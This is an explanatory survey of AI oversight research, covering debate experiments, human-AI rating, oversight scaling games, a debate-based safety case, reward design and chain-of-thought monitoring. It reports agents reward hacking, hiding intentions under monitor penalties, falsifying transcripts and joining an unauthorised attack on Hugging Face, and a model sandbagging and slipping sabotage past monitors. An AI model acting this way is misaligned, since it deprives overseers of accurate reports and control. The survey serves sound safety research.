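On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. On questions about images, debate made no significant difference. The judges in the two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. These judges gained little or nothing from debate when they had the same information as the debaters.

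Judges did no better after three rounds of debate than after one. Irving said in 2026 that models still could not sustain a debate beyond a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours, so these experiments may be weak evidence about debates between much more capable systems.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. Judges then believed a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much more likely to notice a wrong one. Average accuracy can hide this difference. On the reading tasks, the AI chose correctly 88 per cent of the time. If, to use invented figures, one judge accepted 95 per cent of its choices, right or wrong, and another accepted 88 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, their accuracy would be almost the same, at 84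 and 83 per cent. But in training, the first judge would reward nearly all of the AI's mistakes, and the second would reward only half.

Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues called their results weakly promising. They had prompted the models to debate but had not trained them to win, and the theory of debate applies to trained debaters. They had not trained the judges to judge debates either, and the judges' ordinary training probably favoured answering questions directly.

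### Amplified oversight

By 2025 Google DeepMind had settled on the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an AI system's output and could reflect on it without limit. For a surprising move by AlphaGo, the person would have to know every factor that led the program to choose it. The paper proposes that AI systems help find those reasons, and its example is a debate between two copies of a model rather than a series of ever more capable assistants.

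The target resembles Christiano's "universal" overseer, and ARC's objection that a model may know things no assistant can explain applies too. Amplified oversight reduces hard questions to simpler ones that people can supposedly judge, but the DeepMind paper warns that people may be consistently wrong about those as well. It suggests modelling these errors and correcting for them.

The paper plans for systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It describes two lines of defence:

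- **Training an aligned model.** Amplified oversight supplies the feedback. Robust training looks for the situations in which the model needs that feedback.
- **Limiting the damage if that fails.** Developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, with restricted access and records of what it does. A cheap monitor checks all its work and passes suspicious cases to more capable monitors, which may use amplified oversight.

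The paper warns against training a model to satisfy its monitor, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. It also distinguishes its strategy from OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, treating automation as a way to speed up the work and not as the main goal. In 2026 Irving, who had left by then, described Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as all relying on some mixture of scalable oversight, monitoring and training models to have good character. He thought the mixture could work but saw no strong argument that it would, and said he knew less about DeepMind's work on character than about the others'.

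### Combining human and AI raters

An AI rater that is more accurate than people overall may still be worse on some questions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried to find those questions and give them to people. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and already marked accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

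The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because people handled only 15 per cent of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off after seeing which values worked best.

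They then gave people different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences:

| What each person saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

People trusted the AI too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Showing them only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, a kind of one-round debate, made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

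When people with quotations judged the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of this increase, because these ratings came later than the unaided ones and from the same pool of people. In a final round, individuals without help scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1 per cent at the start. By then the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

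Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better at most tasks, because AI raters might sabotage the process and because people are right by definition about what they want. The second reason does not apply to matters of fact. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind study, notes that combining raters works only if people and AI make different mistakes and someone can exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 percentage points.

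## Universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Resolution, 2022–2026

Google DeepMind took the idea of comparing debate with consultancy from New York University (NYU), where Samuel Bowman's group had been testing debate on human judges since 2022. The group's first two experiments found that debate didn't help.

### Two null results

Before training models to write arguments, the group wanted to know whether such arguments helped, so people wrote them in both experiments. Like Anthropic, the group took its questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about 5,000-word stories.

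In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 experienced writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, backing each argument with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They always had the story, and sometimes also had the quotations, either alone or with the arguments. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

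These arguments did not respond to each other, so a misleading one could go unanswered. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes. The judges answered 74.8 per cent of questions correctly when they saw only quotations and 72.2 per cent when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments and rebuttals also showed no benefit when judges were rewarded for abstaining if unsure.

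The judges in both studies could answer without trusting anybody because they could look through the story themselves, but an overseer of a superhuman system might not have a way to do so.

### Hiding the story from the judge

The next NYU study took the story away. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Their score was

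score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who gives the right answer 90 per cent after two extra rounds scores −0.25. One who gives the wrong answer 90 per cent scores −3.42, so the rule punishes confident mistakes heavily.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the story hidden but used language models as debaters, with both people and models as judges. The two studies found:

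| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

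GPT-4's results in the NYU study seem to contradict the others partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 60 per cent of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right less often, 74 per cent of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 also repeated quotations and seldom responded to its opponent's points.

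Khan and colleagues tested the effect of more persuasive arguers. Their models wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the debaters improved more when defending right answers than wrong ones. This supports the claim behind the 2018 proposal that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions that a quotation can help to settle.

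However, choosing among drafts is a much weaker pressure than training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports on models trained to win debates. On harder questions, judges were right 65.7 per cent of the time after a debate, 62.0 per cent after hearing two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 56.7 per cent after hearing one consultant. On easier questions, judges did as well with two consultants as with a debate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the exchange between the debaters.

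Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but they might also find dishonest strategies that the NYU team missed. Barnes and her colleagues had discovered dishonest strategies by repeatedly looking for ways to cheat, whereas the NYU students were just trying to win.

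Both studies also relied on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues expected that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge could not disprove. Their debaters knew more than the judge but were not otherwise more capable.

### When the judge can see the work

Kenton and colleagues had found little or no benefit from debate when weaker judges had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) retested this case with newer models and a different game. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The comparison condition, consultancy, has no critic.

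The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent, because it never catches a mistake. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself:

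| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
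| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the arguments.

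The study shows that debate can help even when the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal. But it weakens the case for debate as Irving and colleagues had described it, because rebuttals made no measurable difference and the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. The useful part of the method was therefore much like OpenAI's CriticGPT, which also criticised work that the reviewer could see.

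Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before deployment whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Measuring the critic's advantage requires problems with known answers, so that check is hardest to make where oversight matters most. They based these conditions on only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. They also trained no models on the judges' verdicts.

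### Elo ratings for overseers

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Engels and colleagues asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. As in chess, the ratings predict who wins:

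P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once it plays perfectly. A simple counting game fitted this pattern fairly well.

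They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. If a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, overseeing a model 800 points stronger in one step would succeed 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76 per cent of the time and all four 33 per cent. Splitting the same gap into five steps would slightly lower the overall success rate, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

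For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps, they estimated:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the killer among them through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
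| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by another model | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent win rate that makes debate look by far the safest is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random wins half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The slopes of the lines may be more useful than these percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better on most question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than Guards did. That result needs careful interpretation, because the more capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding them.

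The percentages are weak forecasts for superhuman AI because they assume that the lines continue without flattening and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The researchers also told the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to, and an AI that role-plays an escape may be unable to escape from a real computer. Engels and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and hoped that others would apply the method in more realistic settings, where it could estimate the probability of losing control of an AI system.

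### A safety case based on debate

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for instance by inventing results.

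In their scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and they then reset the data centre. Debates assess every action the agent takes, and developers keep retraining it on the results. They accept the final paper only if it passes several further debates. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

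| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at the debate game | Further training brings little improvement | The agent might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it |
| An agent that plays the game well is nearly always correct | A proof that debate gives almost the same result as examining every possible argument | People may judge some arguments wrongly in consistent ways |
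| The agent's error rate stays low during use | Training continues throughout | This doesn't work where a few errors could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The agent has few ways to affect the world, and the data centre resets | The agent might save its errors for a coordinated plan |

Deliberately avoiding strategies during training is called exploration hacking. A debater may withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning it, and training can't reward an argument the debater never tries. Buhl and colleagues listed several ideas for detecting this but knew of no reliable method.

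The third and fourth claims require a low-stakes setting, in which ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training. An agent that proposes experiments may meet this condition, but one that controls weapons would not.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case this way, and they left some of the evidence boxes in their diagrams empty. They expected reliable human judgments to be among the hardest parts to secure. Theoretical work, including *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), has since begun to allow for mistakes by the human checker, though without testing any people.

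*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection, that alignment safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a system after its developers have built it. In industries such as aviation, a safety case guides a system's design and follows the system throughout its life. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how developers should train the agent and keep training it during use, but it too is mainly an argument about one kind of failure.

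### Prover-estimator debate

The second claim in the safety case fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a new game designed to prevent this.

In the new game, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, instead of picking out a false one. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them can work out which. Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because she knows no more than he does. But together the estimates imply that one of the ten claims is probably false, so a conclusion that needs all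 ten looks doubtful, and Alice no longer wins with the obfuscated argument.

The proof depends on computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible computation can tell two things apart. Bob's estimates need not be true, so long as Alice can't tell them from the truth. The full game repeats the process on the smaller claims and rewards the debaters in every round. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, but not exponentially more.

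Because Bob's estimates are approximate, the stability assumption requires that the conclusion not depend on small differences between them. As in doubly-efficient debate, a conclusion that needs a long series of separate claims to be true is unstable, because small changes in each estimate can reverse it. An argument supported by many separate pieces of evidence would be stable if most of them could be wrong without changing the conclusion.

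The game returns no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but useless. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence about how many important questions are stable.

The new game also omits cross-examination, so a dishonest debater could use the same word with different meanings in different claims, as the debater in Barnes's experiment did with "the iceberg". Buhl and colleagues hoped that a later version would combine the two methods.

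### From AISI to Resolution

AISI's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme to fund alignment research. In June 2026 Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and several of the team's researchers launched a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. They joined forces with Timaeus, an alignment research group that uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn. The founding team included Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on this theory, and Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case.

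In its founding announcement, Resolution said it wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if its early work went well. It aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. It planned to spend much of the money on AI systems that would do research, with people choosing the directions and checking the results.

Resolution's founders argued that AI companies mostly find out whether a method works by trying it, which gives little reason for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. They wanted to find reasons for confidence in advance, through theory as well as experiments. Since they didn't expect any single approach to succeed, they planned to pursue several, including scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and heuristic arguments like ARC's.

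They expected these approaches to fill gaps in one another. Debate, for example, may be safe when both sides play their best strategies, but that doesn't help if training never produces them. The safety case had little evidence on this point, and learning theory might supply some.

The founders hoped to prove safety guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They did not expect to prove that any real neural network is safe, and how much confidence their approach would justify depends on how closely real training matches the assumptions. They also thought theory would make automated research safer, because proofs and experiments can each catch mistakes that the other misses. However, they cited the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research may contain errors nobody notices, and they were not confident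 that automation would work in time.

Joining an AI company would have given the founders easier access to the newest models, better security and knowledge of how the company trains its systems. They stayed independent partly because they might find only evidence that alignment is very hard, and thought it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also believed that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would draw them away from their own research. Companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an outside group that lacks strong security, which was one reason the founders wanted to build a large organisation that could afford it. They acknowledged that a large organisation might take experienced researchers from smaller groups, and that they did not plan to train many new ones.

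## Oversight of reasoning models, 2024–2026

Debate, critiques and amplification are all attempts to provide a better judge for AI training. From late 2024, AI developers rapidly improved their models at mathematics and programming by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so no judge was needed.

### Rewards from automatic checks

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave more detail about its own training when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards, which a program assigned by comparing the model's final answer to each mathematics problem with the known answer and by running the model's code against tests.

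The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares them with one another. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and nobody has to read any of the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

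An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned this way without any human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. OpenAI had needed people to label reasoning steps to train its earlier step-by-step reward models. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for R1-Zero because it had found that the model being trained may exploit one during long training. It still used reward models meant to capture human preferences when training R1 to be helpful and harmless. Progress in mathematics and code no longer depended on better human judgment, as it still did in most other work.

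### A program that passes its tests and fails its user

Suppose a hospital asks for a program that merges duplicate patient records. The program is tested on three small files and passes if it finds the right number of patients in each. One attempt treats records with the same name and date of birth as one person, which happens to be correct for every record in the test files.

The hospital, however, has 200 patients called John Smith, born over 60 years. They form 19,900 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a date of birth, so the program has about a 60 per cent chance of combining the medical histories of at least two different men.

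A more careful program would also compare addresses, but it would get the same reward. Suppose five of eight attempts use the careless rule, one also compares addresses, and two crash. All six working programs have the same positive advantage, so training reinforces the careless rule five times as often as the careful one. The careless rule becomes more common because it was already the more common way to pass.

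A test file with two John Smiths born on the same day would fix this fault, but someone has to think of it. The tests check only the number of patients in three files, so a person still has to judge whether the program is safe to run on real records.

### Graders, rubrics and critics

To extend rewards to work that is harder to check, developers such as OpenAI have language models grade it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes language models that read transcripts of a model's work and produce scores that help determine that model's reward.

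A grader often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. The principles in Constitutional AI applied to every conversation, but a rubric can be specific to one task. If criterion i has weight w_i, and c_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a simple rule is

reward = (w_1c_1 + … + w_nc_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Suppose someone asks about a headache after a fall, and a rubric gives 5 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking about blood-thinning medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about medicines gets 7 of 10 points, a score of 0.7. If it also recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it still scores 0.7, because no criterion covers doses. The rules for DeepMind's Sparrow had the same weakness.

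It is less clear how much AI companies rely on such methods. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes they have trained models against the models' own critiques ever since o1, in addition to using verifiable rewards, but that he doesn't know for certain because he was not at an AI company in that period. He thinks self-critique works on some fuzzier tasks but eventually breaks down. He also expects companies to keep collecting data on tasks slightly harder to check than the last ones, so that models' skill at fuzzy tasks will lag behind their skill at checkable ones, but not by years.

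Researchers have also used automatic checks to train the graders. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge from the record of a coding agent's work whether the agent succeeded. The grader gets a reward of +1 if its verdict agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. Such a grader can be useful where nobody has written tests. But it would lose a point for correctly rejecting the careless hospital program, because that program passes the tests.

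Research ideas are harder to grade than code. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to assess proposals for machine learning experiments, first on about 11,000 critiques written by Google's Gemini and then by reinforcement learning. The larger critic's accuracy rose from 49.9 to 68.5 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro without special training. A critic that is wrong almost a third of the time can help choose which experiments to run first, but a model rewarded only by that critic would have plenty of errors to exploit.

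Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, asked whether a weak model's criticism could help train a stronger one. Their method has four steps:

1. The strong model answers a question, and the weak model criticises the answer.
2. The strong model revises its answer in the light of the critique.
3. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
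4. The strong model trains to behave without the critique as it would have behaved with it.

| Test | Strong model and weak critic | Before training | Best result during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 14 billion and 3.8 billion parameters | 61.60% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| Graduate-level science | 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters | 38.22% | 42.67% | 39.26% |

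The gain in following instructions lasted, but most of the gain in science did not. The science test had only 121 questions, so even the best result amounts to about five more correct answers. The researchers also used those same questions to identify the best result.

It is also unclear how much the content of the critiques mattered. In a separate test without training, Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 attempts at each instruction-following task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model scored 77.8 per cent without critiques and 90.8 per cent when it revised its answers after receiving them. It still scored 88.0 per cent when they reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second try.

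The third step of the training method also requires known answers. The weak critic doesn't need to solve the problem, but the correct answer has to come from another source, so the study does not yet show how to train on work that nobody can check.

### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

A model trained for long enough against one fixed grader learns to satisfy that grader. Irving gave the example of a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent, learns moves that beat it, and then loses badly to a strong one.

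In July 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents showed how far such behaviour can go. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using a particular flaw, and an automatic scorer decided whether it had succeeded. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

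METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it or alter the transcripts. Agents falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

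OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check transcripts in this way, but the agents targeted the transcripts because they believed it would. Reading a record of an agent's work can catch faults that a test of the final result misses, but this protection fails if the agent can change the record.

The incident is weaker evidence about how training produces such behaviour. It happened during an evaluation, and METR's investigation did not cover the agents' earlier training. Many of the agents also had tasks they could pass only by cheating, so the incident doesn't show how often they would cheat on tasks they could solve.

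METR could study the agents' motives because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. In some, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour, usually with another AI system. The monitor doesn't need to be able to do the task, which makes the method attractive for supervising models more capable than their overseers. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it would not train the model's reasoning to follow company policy or please users, so that the reasoning would remain useful for monitoring.

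In March 2025 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could catch cheating by a stronger reasoning model that was learning to program. The reasoning model received partly written software and had to make all the tests pass. During training, it discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its practice tasks. GPT-4o monitored the model's reasoning, actions and final output, and OpenAI reported that it was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests. It caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

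The full study, *CoT Monitoring*, gives a reason why a model might write down its intention to cheat. A language model chooses each piece of text to fit what came before. If it has just written that a problem seems hard and that it will try skipping some tests, then

P(cheat | reasoning so far) > P(honest fix | reasoning so far)

A reasoning model that writes a plan in its chain of thought is more likely to carry it out. If the plan is to cheat and cheating earns a reward, training reinforces both the planning and the cheating. The chain of thought may still omit much of what determines the model's behaviour, so one that shows no sign of misconduct doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

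Developers might be tempted to penalise a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention. Suppose an honest fix works 30 per cent of the time and cheating always passes the tests, which is worth 1 point. The monitor deducts 1 point whenever it detects cheating. It detects 90 per cent of cheating that the model admits to in its reasoning, but only 20 per cent of cheating that the model doesn't mention. (These figures are invented.)

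| What the model does | Average reward for passing | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries an honest fix | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and admits it in its reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The penalty appears to work at first, because honest attempts now earn more reward than open cheating. But once the model happens to cheat without mentioning it, training favours that over both, and the monitor rarely detects the resulting cheating.

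OpenAI found a similar pattern when it added such a penalty. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. The researchers recommended that developers not train strongly on the reasoning text, even if their models behave somewhat worse as a result.

### A fragile signal

In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and other organisations argued for protecting chain-of-thought monitoring in a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that on hard tasks, a model may have to use its written reasoning as working memory. On easier tasks, it may reveal its intentions only out of habit, which training could change. They also warned that future models might do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Gizmodo noted that the paper called chain-of-thought monitoring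 valuable but "fragile". The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to report the results. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

Even developers that want to avoid training on a model's reasoning have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for several such mistakes, but notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring. It praises OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI has disclosed that its graders also sometimes saw the reasoning of models they were scoring, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of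 monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would do damage. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Models' reasoning may also become harder to read without training on it. OpenAI has observed its models reasoning more about how someone might grade or supervise them, in tests and in games, which it calls "metagaming". Such reasoning is harmless by itself, but a model needs it to get around oversight, and OpenAI warns that models may stop writing it out in a form that people can follow.

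### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a clear decline in chain-of-thought monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

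Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that outside experts were concerned that a method OpenAI used to make Astra more efficient could hasten the end of this kind of monitoring. Based on Astra's behaviour, some researchers said that it appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, has also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

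OpenAI says Astra is nonetheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and received 80 flags, for example, a model with 40 flags could have misbehaved 50 times and been detected at the same rate, or 100 times and been detected at half the rate. A real improvement is plausible, because OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra and most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. But falling monitorability makes flag counts weaker evidence of that improvement.

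OpenAI responded partly by expanding its monitoring. In August it had begun to extend chain-of-thought monitoring beyond its riskiest training runs and internal uses, and it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. It also called for auditing methods that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. ARC's heuristic arguments are one candidate, but they do not yet work on language models.

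### Safety cases for training

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketched a safety case for an AI agent about to start work inside a company. OpenAI applied the idea to an earlier stage, training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Hugging Face attack had shown that waiting until release could be too late, because the agents involved included an internal model.

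OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power. It called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigation.

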